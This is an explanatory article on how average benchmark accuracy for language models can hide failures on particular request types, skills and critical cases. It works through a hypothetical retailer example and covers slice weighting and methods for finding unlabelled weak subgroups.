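# How average benchmark scores for language models hide failures on particular routes, skills and critical cases, and how to find them

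## What an average score measures and how it hides a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. People use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems. For a language model, a system such as GPT, Claude or Gemini that takes in text and produces text, the items might be mathematics problems, software bugs or customer messages. An evaluator runs the model on every item, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers, called the model's accuracy. Accuracy is the most common kind of aggregate score, a single number that summarises the results over all items.

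The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes two things an average score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A company choosing a model for its customers mostly wants to know generalized accuracy, but it also needs to know which questions the model gets wrong, and neither figure shows that. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens publishing only aggregate scores to publishing one exam average and withholding the evidence on individual questions.

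### A worked example

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant to answer customer messages. Its staff collect 1,000 messages as a benchmark: 700 general questions, 200 about orders, 80 about refunds and 20 reports of fraud. They run two models on all of them.

| Kind of request | Items | Share of items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 700 | 70% | 686 (98%) | 665 (95%) |
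| Orders | 200 | 20% | 190 (95%) | 190 (95%) |
| Refunds | 80 | 8% | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Fraud reports | 20 | 2% | 8 (40%) | 19 (95%) |
| All requests | 1,000 | 100% | 956 (95.6%) | 950 (95.0%) |

Model A wins, 95.6 to 95.0. It also misses 12 of the 20 fraud reports, where model B misses one.

Each of the first four rows is a slice: a subset of items that share a stated property, with its own score. Here the property is the kind of request, but it could as well be the customer's language or the length of the message. The aggregate score is a weighted mean of the slice accuracies. If the slices do not overlap and together cover every item, then

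*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where *A* is the aggregate score (an italic *A* on its own never means model A), *a*ᵢ is the accuracy on slice *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that slice's share of all items. The shares add up to 1. For model A the sum is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.956.

The average score weights each slice only by its share of the benchmark. Model A's 3-point advantage on general questions therefore adds 2.1 points to its overall score, while its 55-point deficit on fraud subtracts only 1.1.

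The same sum works when items earn partial credit. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 200 practical tasks from China's national computing exam (66 in Word, 65 in Excel and 69 in PowerPoint). When each model had to write its program in one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 36.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. But Claude led in Word by 41.6 to 30.2, while GPT-5.5 led in Excel by 55.9 to 44.9. The totals would therefore not help an office that mainly uses spreadsheets choose between the two models.

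### Routes, subskills and other ways to cut the items

Many assistants consist of several components behind one text box. A router sends each request down a route, which is the handler, tool or other model that deals with it. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* gives the example of customer service, where general questions, refund requests and technical support each go to different prompts and tools. In the retailer's case, the router should send "someone has used my card" down the fraud route. If the message goes to the refund handler instead, the customer gets the wrong treatment however good that handler is.

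A subskill is a narrower ability that some of the items require, such as unit conversion within mathematics. The same subskill can matter on more than one route. For example, some order questions and most refund requests require working out how many days have passed since a delivery. Models with nearly equal totals can differ widely on a subskill. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) labelled 46,000 items from twelve benchmarks with the skills needed to solve them. The overall scores of three leading models of that year were within 0.4 percent of one another, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18 percent more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19 percent less accurate at applying constitutional law.

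A business-critical subset is a slice on which errors do far more harm than average, however rare its items are. The 20 fraud reports are the obvious example here. Model A makes 44 errors in all and model B makes 50, so model A looks better if every error counts equally. Suppose instead that a missed fraud report does *c* times as much harm as any other mistake. Model A's total harm is then 32 + 12*c* and model B's is 49 + *c*, so model B is better once *c* exceeds about 1.5, and most retailers would set *c* higher than that.

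The last term, fragility, means a large loss of accuracy on a slice after a change that should matter little, or unstable results on the same item. An assistant that finds a parcel when the customer types "Where is my order?" but fails on "wheres my order" is fragile. An average can hide instability completely. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent. The models' results on any given question were fairly consistent for word problems about small tables, but varied more from one attempt to the next when the task was to judge whether arguments are logically valid.

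The office exam is a rougher example. Lv and colleagues translated all 200 tasks into English and ran Claude Opus 4.7 again. Its total barely moved, from 36.6 to 34.7, while Word fell by 8.3 points, Excel fell by 7.6 and PowerPoint rose by 9.6. The translation changed more than the wording, since the translators also had to replace font and style names, and the English names are closer to those PowerPoint's programming interface uses. Still, the total alone would suggest that language made almost no difference to this model.

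### How bad a slice can be

Suppose a buyer knows only the aggregate score. How low could the accuracy on one slice be?

Take a slice with share *w* and accuracy *a*, and let *r* be the accuracy on everything else. The weighted mean has two terms: *A* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r*. For a given *A*, the slice is at its worst when the model is perfect everywhere else. Setting *r* = 1 and solving for *a* gives 1 − (1 − *A*)/*w*. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so the lowest accuracy the slice can have is

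max(0, 1 − (1 − *A*)/*w*).

If a model's average accuracy *A* is 0.95, it gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong. A slice with *w* = 0.05 has 50 items, so it could contain all the errors and have an accuracy of zero. A slice with *w* = 0.20 has 200 items, so at least 150 of its answers are right and its accuracy is at least 75 percent.

A model can fail every item in a slice if that slice's share of the benchmark is no larger than the overall error rate. Model A's error rate is 4.4 percent and fraud reports are 2 percent of the items, so it could get every fraud report wrong and still have the same aggregate score. That score implies an accuracy of at least 45 percent on refunds and at least 93.7 percent on general questions. Even at 99 percent overall, accuracy on a 2 percent slice can be as low as 50 percent.

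Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, an older guide to sorting support messages by what the customer wants, gives "95% (out of 100 tests)" as an example of an accuracy threshold. That threshold allows five errors, so if five of the 100 tests were refund requests, a router could misdirect all of them and still pass.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the same relation for error rates. For a model that gives one fixed answer to each item, the error rate on the worst-served share α of the items is the average error divided by α, or 1 if that is smaller. So a model with 90 percent accuracy always has a worst tenth on which it is entirely wrong. That tenth is just the set of items it got wrong, and they may have nothing in common. If they are scattered over unrelated requests, the model may not do badly on any slice that a person could describe in advance. The formula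 gives the highest error rate that an average score allows on a slice of a given size, but finding out how close a real slice comes to that limit requires measuring it.

When a model answers differently from run to run, each item has a success rate between 0 and 1 instead of being simply right or wrong. The bound still holds, but accuracy on the worst slice may be far above it. Zhai and colleagues describe five models, each 90 percent accurate, arranged so that at least four are right on every item. Picking one of the five at random for each request still gives 90 percent accuracy on average, but accuracy on the worst tenth of the items is 80 percent instead of zero.

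### Dilution and cancellation

An average can conceal a failure in two ways, and they call for different checks.

Dilution occurs when an average hides a slice's failure because the slice is a small share of all items. If the retailer's assistant went from handling every fraud report correctly to handling none correctly, the aggregate score would fall by exactly 2 points, and a team that investigates only larger falls would miss the failure. Any remedy has to include scoring the slice separately.

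Cancellation occurs when gains on some items offset losses on others, so the average hides the losses. Say the retailer installs a new version of its model. Out of 1,000 items, 100 that were wrong are now right, and 80 that were right are now wrong. The average rises by 2 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement, but the outcome has changed for 180 items. This can happen even when no slice is small. The losses may even be spread across all the slices, in which case slice scores would hide them too. Comparing the two versions on each item exposes the losses.

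A bigger benchmark with the same composition would remove neither effect. Ten thousand requests in the same proportions would measure the aggregate more precisely, but fraud would still make up 2 percent of it.

Model A's 0.6-point lead over model B combines a gain of 2.1 points from general questions with losses of 0.4 on refunds and 1.1 on fraud. Orders add nothing to the lead. Anthropic warns that, in a system without separate routes, optimising for one kind of input can hurt performance on others, which is a plausible explanation for such a pattern. Large overall gains can also come with losses on some tasks. When Lv and colleagues let GPT-5.5 work as a coding agent that could run and repair its programs, its exam score rose from 36.2 to 68.8 percent, but it did worse than before on 23 of the 200 tasks.

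### Hidden stratification

Medical imaging researchers named a form of dilution "hidden stratification" before language models were in wide use. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically distinct conditions, which developers seldom label separately. A test set can therefore contain an unlabeled group of patients on whom the model does badly, while larger groups dominate the overall score. They found differences in performance of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets.

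One chest X-ray model detected collapsed lung with an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, who were already being treated, but 0.77 for patients without one, whose lives might depend on a diagnosis.

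The hip-fracture results were milder. A model detected 98.1 percent of all fractures but 91.1 percent of cervical fractures, an uncommon type that made up 13 percent of the cases. On those figures, cervical fractures accounted for roughly three in five of the fractures the model missed.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) identified two main causes of low accuracy on subgroups. Some subgroups are inherently hard because they resemble members of another class. Others are rare, and ordinary training neglects them because it also optimizes for the average. The researchers showed in a simple mathematical case that as a subgroup's share of the data approaches zero, a normally trained model's accuracy on it can also approach zero, while a model trained to do well on its worst subgroup stays nearly perfect. Failures on rare subgroups can therefore be fixed if someone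 knows the subgroup exists. The researchers had some success finding subgroups automatically by clustering the model's internal representations of the images.

Researchers have since taken up the idea in work on language models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to rare facts and minority dialects, and notes that standard leaderboards rarely break their scores down. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 language-model benchmarks and found that they differ widely in how faithfully the overall score represents performance across subject areas.

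### What an average is good for

The aggregate score is still useful because it is inexpensive to produce and much less noisy than any of its parts. The standard error of an accuracy figure, the usual measure of how far chance alone might shift it, shrinks with the square root of the number of items. At 95 percent accuracy, it is about 0.7 points for 1,000 items and nearly 5 points for 20. Model A's 0.6-point lead over model B could therefore easily be luck, but chance could not easily explain its 55-point deficit on fraud, even with only 20 reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

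Averages also carry information about general ability and are a good way to tell strong models from weak ones, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 configurations of leading models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. A single dimension, the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation among them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly reports that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well.

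The remaining fifth of the variation is not all noise. When Zhu predicted each model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis, using several dimensions worked somewhat better than using one, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. The common dimension looks weaker among AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Messier* (2026) compares 55 models across five groups of agent benchmarks, from programming to office workflows. The first dimension explains 54.8 percent of the variation there, and it takes three to reach 80 percent. The two studies differ in models and methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

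An average also helps a buyer less than these percentages suggest, because they describe the spread across dozens of models, some far more capable than others. A company choosing between two finalists has usually eliminated the weak candidates already, so the two are roughly equal in the general ability that an average measures well. Much of the remaining difference between them is in their scores on individual slices.

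## Choosing which slices to measure and how to weight them

A slice gets a score only if someone has labelled the items that belong to it. The retailer's staff labelled their messages by kind of request, and those labels exposed model A's failure on fraud. They did not note which messages were in Spanish, so they cannot say how either model handles Spanish without going back through the whole set.

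Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, advise developers to decide which images their product is meant to handle and name the subsets that matter (disease variants, patient groups, scanner types) before collecting any test data. Developers should also record why they included each subset and store the metadata that identifies it, which is hard or impossible to recover later. The advice is about tissue slides, but the same order of work suits customer messages equally well.

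### Four lists to write before seeing any results

The routes come first because they already exist, and each has a team that can use a bad score to identify which component to repair. But a route may be too broad. General questions make up 70 percent of the retailer's messages and could range from opening hours to whether a toy is safe for a two-year-old. Simple calls in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of how well models call software tools, are also too broad a category, so a single score for them would mislead anyone who works in Java. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-32B got 95.75 percent of these calls right in Python, 74 percent in JavaScript and 62 percent in Java.

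Scoring by subskill reveals faults that several routes share. If the assistant miscounts the days since a delivery, it may make a few mistakes on orders and a few on refunds, but neither team sees enough of them to worry. Subskills are hard to label because two people may disagree about which ones a message needs. When a message needs three, a wrong answer does not show which one failed. The list can also grow without end, so it makes sense to keep only subskills the team could improve, for instance by adding a date calculator.

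The third list holds cases where a mistake is expensive or irreversible, such as fraud reports, payouts and cancelled orders. The people who deal with the consequences, such as the complaints desk, can identify these cases. The list tends to grow too long because every department considers its own requests critical. Asking each department for an example of an actual loss keeps it short.

The last list covers operating conditions: long inputs, conversations that resume after a break, vague wording, other languages and tools that break. These are easy to forget because they are unrelated to what the customer wants, but they can matter more than the topic. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models at three input lengths, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Velvet-14B scored 85.5 percent at about 4,000 tokens,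 34.4 percent at 16,000 and zero at 32,000, although its stated limit is 128,000. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same stated limit, still scored 87.3 percent at 32,000. In *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.2 agent's score on one set of customer-service tasks fell from 81 percent to 61 percent when tools returned faulty output, and to 72 percent when the disturbance came from the simulated user.

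Messages that customers wrote in other languages are safer test material than translations, because translating can change more than the language, as the office exam showed. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) includes school-exam questions written in Arabic alongside translated ones, and labels multiple-choice options with Arabic letters to match real use.

A slice may not measure what its name suggests. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories are built around a turn where the model lacks a tool or a piece of information and should hold back. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that BFCL scores every turn except that one. GPT-5.4 came fourth of eight models on the official multi-turn score, with 34.0 percent. The researchers then scored the decision itself on 223 pairs of complete and incomplete requests. GPT-5.4 attempted the call on 83.4 percent of the complete requests and held back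 on 78.0 percent of the incomplete ones, the best result among the seven models they could compare. A company whose customers often make vague requests could easily have passed over the right model by relying on the official score.

### Too many slices, and slices drawn too late

Four routes, three languages and two message lengths make 24 slices. Even if the retailer's messages were divided evenly among them, each slice would have only about 42. Even with more messages, if each slice has a 5 percent probability of looking bad by chance and the slices are independent, there is a 71 percent probability that at least one of the 24 will look bad.

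It is usually better to let slices overlap. A Spanish refund request then counts under both refunds and Spanish, and Spanish refunds get their own slice only if someone has reason to expect trouble there. However, Homeyer and colleagues warn that a subset can be unbalanced in some other respect. If most Spanish messages are refund requests, a low Spanish score may only reflect a problem with refunds. Comparing Spanish refund requests with other refund requests would show whether the language also matters.

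Slices chosen after reading the errors have a different problem, because a long enough search through any model's errors will find some description that fits part of them. Suppose the staff notice that 6 of model A's 14 errors on general questions mention gift cards. That is worth following up, and the radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains worked in the same way. But those 6 errors suggested the slice, so they can't also count as evidence for it, and the team needs new gift-card messages to test it. Choosing late also makes it easy to drop a slice on which a favoured model does badly. A dated list of slices, written before the first run, makes it easy to spot any that were added or dropped later.

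### Averaging over items or over slices

Once the slices exist, someone has to decide how to combine them. The average over items, or micro-average, counts every message equally. The average over slices, or macro-average, scores each slice first and then gives all *k* of them the same weight:

*A*ₛₗᵢcₑ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ) / *k*

For model A this is (98 + 95 + 90 + 40) / 4, or about 80.8 percent. Model B scores 95 percent on every slice, so its average stays at 95 percent. Model A was 0.6 points ahead and is now about 14 points behind, although neither model's answers changed.

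The slice average keeps a rare slice from having almost no effect on the score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues illustrate this with ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark with far more questions on biology than on geography or physics. When every question counts equally, a model that is good mainly at biology can appear to beat one that performs more evenly across subjects.

Weighting slices equally is hard to justify. It makes one fraud report count as much as 35 general questions, though nobody chose that ratio. The result also depends on how finely the items are divided. If the staff split general questions into four topics and model A scored 98 percent on each, its slice average would rise from 80.8 to 88.1. The slice average is probably most useful as a warning. When it differs from the item average by 15 points, some small slice has a score far from the rest, and someone should look at the individual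 scores.

### From the test mix to the live mix

A company usually wants to know how often the assistant will be right on its own customers' messages, and for that the weights should be the shares of live traffic. If *v*ᵢ is the share of slice *i* in live traffic, then

*A*ₗᵢᵥₑ = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₖ*a*ₖ

Suppose fraud reports make up 5 percent of live messages instead of 2, and the other three kinds shrink in proportion. Outside fraud, model A is right on 948 of 980 messages, or 96.73 percent, so its live accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9673 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 93.9 percent. Model B stays at 95.0 percent, so the ranking reverses. The two models are equally accurate when fraud makes up about 3.1 percent of traffic.

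That break-even point is worth working out first, because it determines how precisely the team needs to know the live mix. If staff label 1,000 random live messages by hand and find that 5 percent report fraud, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so the whole range is above 3.1 percent. The router's own logs are a poor substitute for hand labels, because a fraud report wrongly sent to the refund handler appears in them as a refund request.

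Reweighting also lets a team collect extra items for a rare slice without distorting the overall score. Suppose the retailer adds 180 fraud reports to measure that slice more precisely, and model A again handles 40 percent of them correctly. Its plain item average drops to 87.1 percent only because the benchmark now contains more fraud. Weighting each slice by its share of live traffic brings the average back to 93.9 percent.

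The formula corrects only the proportions of the slices. It works only if the fraud reports in the test resemble the ones customers send now, which may not be true when a new scam appears. It also cannot account for kinds of requests missing from the benchmark, because they have no scores to reweight.

### How published benchmarks set their weights

Public leaderboards have no traffic of their own on which to base weights, so their designers must use judgement. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that ranges from single tool calls to long tasks and includes items on which the model should abstain. The documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit that runs BFCL's fourth version, lists the weights of that version's five categories. The table applies these weights to the category scores that Dong and colleagues report for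 a large and a small model from the same family.

| Category | Official weight | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic tasks (web search and memory) | 40% | 39.0 | 12.3 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 30% | 45.4 | 35.4 |
| Single-turn calls, user-contributed ("live") | 10% | 68.9 | 80.9 |
| Single-turn calls, expert-written ("non-live") | 10% | 37.4 | 90.2 |
| No tool should be called | 10% | 81.7 | 77.2 |
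| Total with official weights | | 48.0 | 40.4 |
| Total with equal weights | | 54.5 | 59.2 |

The large model leads by 7.6 points under the official weights, but the small one leads by 4.7 points under equal weights. A company whose assistant makes only single calls might do better with the small model. The company should first find out why the large one scored 37.4 on the expert-written calls, because such an odd score could come from the format of the answers. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* describes a case in which a known formatting fault gave gpt-oss-20b zero on every item that needed parallel calls.

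When two models' scores are closer, their ranking is even more sensitive to the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro by 73.2 to 72.5 with the official weights, but both score 78.2 with equal weights.

Because the no-tool items count for only a tenth of the total, a real loss on them can go unnoticed. *TOUMAII* (2026) gives scores for a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, before and after further training on tool calls. In one version, accuracy on the no-tool items fell from 75.97 to 69.11 percent, but the total fell only from 37.76 to 37.58, mainly because the agentic score rose. *TOUMAII* excluded web search, which needs an outside service, from its evaluation. Yet the official formula reproduces the reported totals only if the near-zero web-search scores are included and count for a fifth of the total.

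Giving the no-tool items more weight causes the opposite problem. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* averages four BFCL categories equally. Minerva-7B scored zero on the three that require tool calls and 99.9 on the fourth, which consists largely of items where the model should not call a tool. Its average of 25.0 put it above deepseek-moe-16b-chat, which got some calls right but averaged 22.5. Without the fourth category, Minerva averages 0 and the DeepSeek model 4.9. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports on a theorem-proving model that got 10.75 percent of simple Python calls and 95.83 percent of the no-tool items right. After the lightest round of retraining on tool use, it got 93.5 percent of the Python calls right but only 21.67 percent of the no-tool items.

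If a model can pass a slice by always doing the same thing, the benchmark needs a second slice where doing that is wrong. An assistant that treated every message about a card as fraud would get all of the retailer's fraud reports right, so the retailer also needs to test it on harmless messages about cards.

Leaving a subject out gives it a weight of zero. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that one of Stanford's HELM leaderboards uses all 57, while another, HELM Lite, uses only five, including econometrics and US foreign policy. The same model often has different MMLU scores on the two leaderboards. HELM Arabic instead caps large subsets at 1,000 randomly chosen items each.

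Even equal weights may not give tasks equal influence on the average. For its HELM Long Context leaderboard, Stanford CRFM (2025) averaged the scores from five tasks, using 100 items from each. Scores on one question-answering task ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, so that task can add up to 0.064 to the gap between two models' averages. Scores on the summarisation task ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176, so it can add at most 0.013.

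The same leaderboard shows how to test whether a ranking depends on its weights. Palmyra X5 was fourth overall but first at finding one of several near-identical passages in a long conversation. Raising that task's weight from 20 to 28 percent, with the other four tasks sharing the rest equally, would move Palmyra to second. To pass the leader, GPT-4.1, Palmyra would need the task to have a weight of about 68 percent. So GPT-4.1's first place is fairly robust, but the order just below it is close to arbitrary.

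### A slice plan for the retailer

The plan below has one row per slice. The owner decides what counts as a correct answer and keeps the definition up to date. Every message falls into exactly one of the first four slices, so only those four go into the weighted average. The other slices overlap with them, and the team reports their scores separately. In practice the live shares would come from a hand-labelled sample of recent conversations, but here they are invented, like the rest of the example.

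| Slice and definition | Reason for inclusion | Test share | Live share | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions: anything not in the next three rows | Most of the traffic | 70% | 67.9% | Customer service manager |
| Orders: asks about an order or wants to change it | Wrong answers lead to repeat contacts | 20% | 19.4% | Logistics manager |
| Refunds: asks for money back | Errors cost money directly | 8% | 7.8% | Refunds manager |
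| Fraud reports: says someone else used the customer's card or account | Delay can cost the customer money | 2% | 5.0% | Head of fraud |
| Fraud look-alikes: mentions a card or payment but no fraud | Exposes an assistant that cries fraud too often | 3% | 3% | Head of fraud |
| Date counting: the answer depends on days elapsed | Orders and refunds both need it | 9% | 9% | Lead developer |
| Irreversible actions: the assistant may pay out money or cancel an order | Staff cannot undo a mistake | 6% | 6% | Finance manager |
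| Vague messages: an essential detail is missing | The assistant should ask, not guess | 5% | 11% | Customer service manager |
| Spanish: the customer writes in Spanish | Developers mostly test in English | 2% | 8% | Spanish-language support lead |
| Long conversations: more than 20 earlier messages | Accuracy can fall as inputs grow | 0% | 4% | Lead developer |
| Resumed conversations: the customer returns after a day or more | The assistant must recall what it promised | 0% | 6% | Lead developer |

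The two zeros appear because the staff built the benchmark from single messages. No choice of weights can make up for missing conversations, so the staff need to collect some long and resumed ones before they choose between the models.

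## Finding weak slices that nobody has labelled

A slice plan covers only the weaknesses that someone thought of in advance. Few hospitals would have thought to score an X-ray model separately on patients without a chest drain, and the retailer's staff did not think of gift cards. To find slices like these, a team has to start from the items and the model's mistakes and look for a property that the failures share.

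### Labelling, reading and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three techniques on medical images, and all of them carry over to text.

In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses and labels the test items with them. On hip X-rays, this showed that the model detected 90.0 percent of subtle fractures, compared with 98.1 percent of all fractures, though the test set had only 38 subtle ones. The retailer's slice plan is such a list. The method can't reveal weaknesses tied to properties missing from the list, and the list goes out of date when a new treatment or scam appears.

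Error auditing means reading the mistakes and looking for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. It takes less work than labelling everything. Model A made 44 errors on the retailer's benchmark, so one person could read them all in a morning. But the reader has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subclass may contribute only one or two mistakes. Reading some of the correct answers also helps, because six errors that mention gift cards are weak evidence of a weakness if gift cards are just as common among the messages the model got right.

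In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts the items into groups and a person then inspects the groups with high error rates. The researchers used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, with each image represented by the numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. They tried two to five groups, ignored any with 100 images or fewer, and picked out a pair with very different error rates. Among patients with a collapsed lung, 17 percent of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, against 84 percent in the low-error group, a difference that anyone comparing the two would probably have noticed. On bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated images with metal hardware from those without. Hardware appeared in 29 percent of one group and 26 percent of the other, although the model was much better at images with hardware than at the rest.

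Later methods use more information to form clusters. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Domino method, which combines a general description of each image with the tested model's predictions. On photographs of skin lesions, the adapted method found a group of 738 images, of which the model classified only 5 percent correctly. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. Scoring the model by patient sex, age and the other recorded attributes had not revealed any gap that large.

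Most of this work dealt with image classifiers, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out. Test items for language models are harder to cluster because there are several plausible features to cluster on, and each gives different groups.

### Sorting items by the skill they require

The most direct approach is to have a language model tag each item with the skill it tests, as Moayeri and colleagues did for their 46,000 items. But in a single layer of tags, some may be too broad to act on, such as "algebra", and others may cover only three items, such as "factoring cubic polynomials".

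Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, therefore arranged the skills in a tree, which they build in four stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each item requires, leaving out the item's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar vectors.
3. K-means splits the items into groups, then splits each group again, down to single items. At every split the program tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates them best.
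4. A language model names each branch by summarising the names of the branches below it.

The program then works down the tree from the top, testing at each branch whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chose. It reports a branch as a weakness only if every sub-branch with enough items is also significantly below the threshold; otherwise it continues downwards. So if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, the program reports abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 percent of the items on combinations and arrangements but 49.1 percent of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

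Nobody knows a real model's full list of weaknesses, so it is hard to check whether such a tree finds the right ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore invented results for an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses. At most list lengths, their method recovered these weaknesses better than either of two rival methods did at its best. One rival, TextDiff, prompts a language model to describe what distinguishes a sample of failed items from a sample of solved ones. The other, QualEval, assigns items to a flat list of about 20 skills. To name 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as the tree, and QualEval about eight times as much.

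The tree has one serious gap for the retailer, which is that it groups items by skill and drops their content. A gift-card question might end up under "explaining a store policy" with questions about parking and opening hours. Failures caused by wording, such as "wheres my order", would also be scattered across the branches. A person reading the errors might catch both kinds of failure.

### Grouping items by the model's output probabilities

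Uzunoğlu and colleagues cluster items by how the model responds to them. They then use a single number, Harmony, to measure how evenly the model performs across the clusters.

The first step is to give the model a question with its correct answer. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Averaging over the positions gives one probability distribution for the item, *P*ᵢ. The similarity of two items is

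*S*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−(τ/2) × [*D*(*P*ᵢ‖*P*ⱼ) + *D*(*P*ⱼ‖*P*ᵢ)])

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical, which makes the similarity 1. The factor τ sets the scale, and the researchers take it as 1 divided by the median divergence. They then run spectral clustering, which groups items that are strongly linked by similarity. They try every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and keep the one that gives the most compact clusters.

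To test the clustering, they wrote questions along with paraphrases of them and decoys that reuse the wording but ask something else. Their similarity measure matched 77.7 percent of the paraphrases and 2.1 percent of the decoys. A small ordinary text-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, matched 54.1 percent of the paraphrases and 21.1 percent of the decoys. The new measure had a smaller advantage at sorting school exam questions by subject. It scored 55.4 and the text embedding 47.4, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

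The second step turns the cluster accuracies into a score. With *w*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ and *A* as before, each slice gets a closeness value

*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *A*)/*b*)²)

which is 1 if the slice's accuracy equals the average and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The bandwidth *b* determines how fast it falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the slice accuracies from their own median, or 0.02 if that is larger. Multiplying closeness by size and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives

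*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢ / (*w*₁*K*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*K*ₖ)

and Harmony is the entropy of these values, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

The retailer's four labelled slices can stand in for clusters. For model A, *b* is 0.059 and the values are:

| Slice | Share *w* | Accuracy *a* | Closeness *K* | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
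| General questions | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Orders | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Refunds | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Fraud reports | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Model A's Harmony is 0.51. Model B's is only 0.61, even though it scores 95 percent on every slice. Its closeness values are all 1, so *p* is each slice's share of the benchmark, and the unequal slice sizes alone keep its Harmony below 1. If the benchmark had 250 messages of each kind, model B's Harmony would be 1.

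Harmony ranks the two models sensibly, but it can fall when a model improves and rise when it gets worse. Suppose the retailer fixes model A's worst fault by raising its fraud accuracy from 40 to 95 percent. Harmony falls to 0.40 because three of the slices are now close together, which shrinks the bandwidth to 0.022 and makes refunds, at 90 percent, count as far from the average. If model A instead missed every fraud report, Harmony would rise to 0.55, because the lower average is closer to the accuracy on refunds. A release rule that required high Harmony could therefore block the improved model and pass the worse one.

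Uzunoğlu and colleagues use Harmony mainly for a somewhat different purpose, which is to compare benchmarks. They average it over 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. When they removed near-duplicate items from each benchmark, which made the remaining clusters more even, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but often changed significantly on those with low Harmony. In two OLMo 2 models, further training raised Harmony after an initial dip while overall accuracy barely improved, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the change.

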